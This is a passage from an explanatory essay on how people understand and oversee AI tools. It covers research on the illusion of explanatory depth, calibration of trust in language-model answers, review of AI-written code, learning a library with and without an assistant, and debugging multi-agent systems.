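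This explains the lack of a benefit, but not harm. The lesson would do harm if it also created a false expectation. Someone who learns that the assistant proposes likely continuations and filters them has some reason to expect correct grammar, since most published text is grammatical. The explanation would have been fair for an ordinary assistant, but it left out the step that added the mistakes, so it gave the structural group a misleading model of this one. The group could see the mistakes as they wrote, though, so the false expectation may not have lasted long.

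Another possible explanation is the length of the training video. The structural group's video was five minutes longer, and they watched it before a timed writing task. The researchers suspect that the extra length led some people to misread a simple question. If so, it could also have made them slightly less careful as proofreaders.

The experiment cannot separate these explanations. A follow-up could show one group an irrelevant video of the same length and tell another group that two in five suggestions contain a mistake near the beginning. If the second group did best, the useful knowledge would be about the tool's errors rather than how it works, as it was in Cabrera and colleagues' woodpecker study.

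Repeating the study with a different kind of error would also help. Current assistants seldom make grammatical mistakes like these and are more likely to invent a qualification the applicant does not have. Applicants could notice this without understanding language models, but they would have to compare the suggestion with their own history instead of checking its grammar.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

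An explanation can make people feel that they understand a tool much better than they do. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. People first learned a seven-point rating scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They used it to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. Then they wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their scores fell.

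People overestimate their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures. Someone who tries to name the capital of Brazil immediately finds out whether they know it. People have no such clear test of whether they know how a zipper works, and they seldom have to explain it. They may also mistake knowing the names of the main parts for knowing how the parts work together.

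The question "How does this work?" is also confusing because it can mean either how to use a device or how its mechanism works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks it while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker, and who wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. People who can operate a device may therefore feel they understand its mechanism. This could be why Gaspar and colleagues' less informed drivers felt so well prepared after learning which lever to press.

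*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of an AI system produce the illusion. The system predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan by combining the votes of 100 decision trees, which considered seven facts about each borrower. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a table, with colours showing how much each fact had raised or lowered the predicted risk. The average risk was 32%. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by 7 percentage points.

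Each of these explanations concerns one borrower. To understand the system, a participant has to work out general rules from many explanations, and the same fact about a borrower can have different effects depending on the other facts. Chromik and colleagues suspected that people would see which facts mattered in a few cases and feel that they understood the rest.

In the study, 40 people took part under a moderator's supervision and another 107 worked alone online. Participants explored the explanations, described in writing how the system made its predictions, and then answered eight questions about what it would predict for new borrowers. Finally, they saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

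| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.3 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| After describing the system | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| After the test, before the results | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| After seeing the results | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The explanations raised participants' ratings of their own understanding, but participants answered on average fewer than three of the eight questions correctly, when guessing would have got them about two. By the end, 63% of the supervised participants and 72% of those online rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

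Part of the fall is to be expected from people who have just seen a poor test result. The drop after the writing task is closer to Rozenblit and Keil's illusion, but it was significant only among the supervised participants, who also spent more time on the task. The researchers did not test anyone on the predictions without explanations, so the study cannot show how much people learned from the explanations. But feeling well informed was a poor predictor of passing the test.

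The illusion could have contributed to Rismani and colleagues' result. After watching a nine-minute video, people who can talk about a language model and a filter may feel that they understand the assistant, including how it goes wrong. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) cites earlier work showing that people are especially likely to misinterpret an explanation when they cannot easily see what it leaves out. Nothing in the video indicated that it had left out the source of the mistakes.

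According to *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026), a conceptual paper, people also confuse feeling that they understand a system with being able to intervene in it. This confusion could make them less careful when using a writing assistant. However, the structural group did not feel significantly more in control than the functional group, and Rismani and colleagues did not ask people how well they thought they understood the assistant. The link between the illusion and the faulty suggestions is therefore still a guess.

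### How sure people are of a language model's answers

Language models usually explain their answers, whether or not the answers are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied what people infer from these explanations. Some of these researchers had worked with Kelly on what people expect of AI across whole topics, but here they looked at individual answers.

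Researchers showed 301 people questions that a language model had answered and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions, so they had to judge mainly by the model's explanation.

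The researchers compared people's judgements with the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer. Users do not normally see this number. A model can be confident and wrong, but its confidence still helps identify which answers to doubt.

A person's confidence is poorly calibrated when it is too high or too low overall. To measure calibration error, the researchers grouped answers by how confident people were, then averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Suppose people are 90% sure of half their answers and get 60% of those right, and are 50% sure of the other half and get 40% of those right. The gaps are 30 and 10 percentage points, so the calibration error is 20 points.

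People can also be no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, which is a problem of discrimination. AUC measures discrimination as the probability that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Someone can know a model's overall accuracy without knowing its error boundary, or where it makes mistakes. If a model is right 55% of the time, someone who gives every answer a 55% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers to reject.

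| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling whether the models' answers were correct, while the models' internal confidence was a much better guide. On the multiple-choice questions, people were also too confident overall. Their overconfidence was probably greater than in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right. Current models would do much better on the same questions, but that would not by itself help people recognise the remaining errors.

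In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations, compared with 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

People were least confident when the model's wording expressed uncertainty and most confident when it expressed certainty. So the researchers estimated what would happen if a model's wording always matched its internal confidence, using only the ratings they had already collected where the two matched. Both calibration and discrimination improved, though nobody had used a model whose wording matched its confidence throughout.

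Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge when the model was right, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose an answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Han and colleagues' participants could send a doubtful sentence to a professional translator, but these participants could rely only on their own knowledge.

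## Programmers reviewing code written by AI

Unlike the people who judged language models' multiple-choice answers, programmers can run the code a model writes and will notice if it crashes. But faulty code often runs without crashing and gives plausible results, so programmers also review the code, reading it to judge whether it does what it should.

A reviewer can draw on a mental model of the tool, which covers the mistakes the AI system tends to make, and a mental model of the code, which covers what the code should do and how it does it. Pilots rarely need this distinction, because an autopilot's output is the movement of an aircraft, which they understood before they used an autopilot. A coding assistant writes new code each time, and the programmer has to work out how that code works, so a programmer can know the assistant well without understanding the code, or the reverse.

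### A refund that goes wrong in leap years

Suppose that a programmer at an insurance company asks an assistant for a function, a small reusable piece of code, that calculates the refund when a customer cancels a one-year policy. The assistant writes this in the Python language:

```python
def refund(premium, start, cancelled):
    """Return the unused part of a one-year premium."""
    days_used = (cancelled - start).days
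    return round(premium * (365 - days_used) / 365, 2)
```

The function takes the price of the policy, its start date and the cancellation date. It counts the days used and calculates the refund for the remaining days, rounded to the nearest penny. This is correct for most policies, but the function assumes that every policy year has 365 days, and one that includes 29 February has 366. If a customer pays £732 for a policy that starts on 1 January 2028 and cancels it on 1 July, 182 days have passed and 184 remain. At £2 a day the refund should be £368, but the function gives £367. The function doesn't crash, and a test with dates from an ordinary year will pass.

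| | Model of the tool | Model of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the fault | This assistant tends to fill gaps in a request with common defaults, so look for one here | The company refunds customers by the actual number of days in the policy year |
| Locating it | The request did not mention 365, so the assistant must have supplied it | Both 365s stand for the length of the policy |
| Repairing it | The next request should state the rule, and the new version will need checking too | Both numbers have to change together |

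A reviewer who changes only the first 365 to 366 gets a refund of £369.01, and one who changes only the second gets £366. Changing both would make refunds wrong in ordinary years, so the function has to calculate the length of each policy. An obvious way is to add one to the year of the start date, but Python raises an error if the policy starts on 29 February, because the next year has no such date. The reviewer then has to know when the company considers that policy to end.

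Programmers can use their mental model of the tool to decide where to look, but not to establish that 365 is wrong. Another insurer might divide by 365 every year, and the same code could be right for that company.

Reviewers can learn some of a tool's general tendencies from studies such as *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), which compared more than 500,000 Python and Java samples. Code from three language models was simpler and more repetitive than human-written code. It also had more unused parts, more hard-coded debugging and more high-risk security vulnerabilities. Such findings help reviewers decide what to check first, but they would not help them find the leap-year fault, and they go out of date as developers replace the models.

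### Learning a library with and without an assistant

Programmers used to build much of their mental model of the code by writing it. Shen and Tamkin tested how much programmers learn when an AI assistant can write the code for them, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library (ready-made code for other programs to use) for asynchronous programming, which lets a program work on one task while waiting for another to finish.

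Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, which were to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on the language model GPT-4o that could read their code and supply a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without using AI. It tested concepts, reading code and debugging, which here meant finding and explaining faults in short pieces of code.

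The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the study. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15%. The difference was statistically significant and equal to about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was not significant. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and the AI group scored lower at every level of experience.

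The gap was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, so this needs confirming, but they offer a reasonable explanation. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, while the median participant with AI ran into one. Some errors were specific to Trio, such as calling a function instead of passing the function itself to Trio. Someone who has worked out that mistake is more likely to recognise it in a quiz.

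Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
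| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

People who asked for explanations scored about as well as the group without AI. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference, so asking for explanations probably helped because people thought about the code, not just because they spent longer on it.

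However, the groups are tiny, and as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, people chose how to use the assistant. Those who kept asking for fixes may have done so because they were already lost. The same paper describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores, most of all for people who had used it to explain concepts. In other trials it describes, with 1,222 people, assistance lowered later unaided performance, and the harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. So the average effect of an assistant may depend largely on what people ask it for.

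Shen and Tamkin's quiz measured one part of participants' mental model of the code, their understanding of Trio. The results suggest that people who have an assistant do the work will be worse at finding faults in Trio code soon afterwards, whoever wrote it. The quiz did not test whether participants knew what mistakes the assistant, GPT-4o, tends to make. They also had little opportunity to learn about these mistakes, because the assistant could solve both tasks correctly.

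Unlike the less informed drivers in the cruise control study, the AI group did at least rate its own learning lower than the other group rated its own. One participant admitted to being "lazy" about reading the introduction to Trio.

### The same code with and without an AI label

Reviewers' mental model of the tool is harder to study, because AI-written code differs from human code in many ways besides its author. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using only human-written code from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT. They planted faults in the code, labelled some segments as the work of a fictional AI tool, and added the request that had supposedly produced each labelled segment. Thirty-two software practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four files of about 77 lines while an eye tracker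 recorded where they looked. Each segment carried the label for some participants and not for others.

The label made people look at the code for longer. They spent about five seconds more on one six-line segment that normally took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds more (a 60% increase) on a 25-line segment. The label made little difference on very short segments. The length of the jumps their eyes made between stops did not change. Short jumps are a sign of close, line-by-line reading, so participants did not seem to be reading the labelled code more closely, although many said they were.

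Looking at code for longer may still help reviewers find errors. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who spent more time looking at faulty code found more bugs. But as in the Berlin experiments, these people may have looked longer because they had already noticed something.

In interviews, 20 participants said they had judged all the code by the same standards. The other 12 had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and checked for readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A test manager with six years' experience expected more logical errors from people than from AI, and paid little attention to code labelled as AI-written unless there was time to spare. A developer with two years' experience expected AI to make errors that the tests would miss.

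These beliefs could lead the test manager to approve the refund function because it is tidy and readable. The developer would examine the calculation, but would still need to know the company's rule. Fourteen participants also used the request shown in the label, some to check that the code did what was requested and some to understand the code. Neither use would reveal the leap-year fault if the request had not mentioned the rule.

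Khojah and colleagues recorded participants' beliefs about the tool, but they told participants that they would not assess their performance and did not count how many planted faults anyone found. Shen and Tamkin tested people's ability to find faults without measuring their beliefs about the tool. Neither experiment gives a detection rate for AI-written code or shows whether an accurate mental model of the tool would raise it, and there is little evidence on this central question.

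Evidence about expertise is similarly indirect. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study in which beginners accepted generated code without checking it. In another study, 22 professional analysts checked data analyses produced by AI. They first looked at what the tool had done, and only asked whether the result made sense if something looked wrong. This saves effort, but an analyst who worked this way could easily approve the refund function, because nothing in it looks wrong.

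### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

Reviewers also need time to apply what they know. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. Developers there submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before merging them into the shared code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

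By the tenth month, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
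|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the record can't show that, just as the clicks couldn't in the Berlin experiments.

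He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of all changes. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures depend on somebody noticing a fault, and a refund £1 short could go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects of this kind.

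Reviewers scrutinised AI-written code rather than just approving it. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging and drew about 9% more human comments, but went through no more rounds of review. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which Zhong et al. found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. The two studies made different comparisons, so both results could be right.

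This was one company, with enthusiastic management and no limit on spending for AI tools. The fall in review may be smaller in open-source projects for AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and that the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it.

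At He and colleagues' company, AI reviewers partly replaced people. This matters if AI and human reviewers miss different faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on functions with planted bugs that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade, such as an insurance calculation that always divided by 365. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the AI model and how well hidden the convention was in the code. One bug, a flat tax rate where the rate should rise with income, was visible in the arithmetic, but others left no such clue. An employee who knows the convention can catch a bug that leaves no clue, but only by reading the code.

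It is unclear whether explanations help people use an AI reviewer's advice better. In an experiment with 34 participants, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that fuller explanations increased trust in the AI reviewer. But participants who trusted it more were no more likely to follow its recommendation to accept or reject a change.

### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

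An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions, such as opening a web page or running code, and receives the result of each before choosing the next. Because later steps build on earlier ones, a failure may become visible many steps after the one that caused it.

Suppose the insurance company asks an agent to build its whole cancellation system. At step 5, the agent opens an out-of-date copy of the policy terms. It writes the refund function from that copy at step 20 and the tests from the same copy at step 30, so the function passes them. At step 60, the monthly accounts don't balance. The accounting code is correct, so a programmer who examines it will find nothing wrong, and adjusting the accounts until they balance will hide the error. To find the cause, the programmer has to trace the wrong figure back through 55 steps, most of which the agent carried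 out correctly.

Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, studied how developers debug a team of five AI agents that work by sending each other messages. One agent plans the work and instructs the others, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. One task was to find the New York Yankees baseball player with the most walks in 1977 and report his number of at bats. The team gave a wrong answer after 71 messages. A second task, about the birthplaces of US presidents, also ended in a wrong answer, after 90 messages.

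Developers who read the baseball messages found several errors. The planning agent had left out important steps, such as sorting the table of players by walks, and the browsing agent had misread the table. The agents also tended to report the figures of a more famous player. Any of these errors could produce a wrong final number, and developers could not tell which one had done so from the number alone.

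Epperson and colleagues built an interface called AGDebugger to help developers find the cause of a failure. It saves the state of every agent before each message, so a developer can go back to an earlier message, edit it and run the team again from there. A diagram shows how the runs branch. Each edit tests a theory about the cause, such as that the run failed because the planner didn't tell the browsing agent to sort the table first. The Lion Air captain ran a similar test when he switched the trim motor back on.

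In the first part of the study, six people each had 15 minutes per run to look for the errors in two failed runs. They used AGDebugger for one and a version without the editing or the diagram for the other. With AGDebugger, they read for about 10 minutes on average before trying an edit. Five of the six preferred AGDebugger, but the participants' descriptions of the errors were equally good with either version. Six people are too few to rule out an improvement in diagnosis.

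In the second part, eight other people received a list of the errors that the first group had found. They had 30 minutes to get the agents to the right answer, and only two succeeded. The other six failed even though the list gave them most of the diagnosis, whereas an operator of the phaser panel who had identified the failed part knew almost immediately what to do.

One reason was that they lacked a model of the tool. The browsing agent could carry out only one action per instruction, such as opening a page or clicking a button. Some participants told it to visit three websites and then report back, as they might reasonably ask a person to do, but the agent could not do this. Nobody changed the agents' settings, apparently for fear of breaking something they did not understand. Epperson and colleagues concluded that steering was easier for people who knew how the agents worked inside. This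 fits Kieras and Bovair's argument, because the useful knowledge was about which instructions would have an effect. But Epperson and colleagues based their conclusion on watching and interviewing a few people. They did not measure what participants believed about the agents or relate those beliefs to the participants' success.

The two people who succeeded had both edited messages near the start of the run. One suggested using code instead of searching the web, and the other had the agents sort the table before doing anything else. An early edit can prevent an error from spreading, but after a late edit the language model still receives all the earlier messages and may follow them instead. One participant resorted to capital letters to stop the agents from summarising a whole page.

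The participants all worked at one company, and the agents date from 2024. Current agents would probably answer both questions, but people also give them much longer jobs, so there are more steps to search when something goes wrong.

Even a successful edit is weak evidence about the cause of an error, because a language model can respond differently to the same message. The new run might have succeeded without the edit, a coincidence like the one at Kegworth. Developers can guard against this by running the original and edited versions several times each, as long as the agents' actions are reversible. Going back to an earlier message does not undo an email that an agent has already sent.
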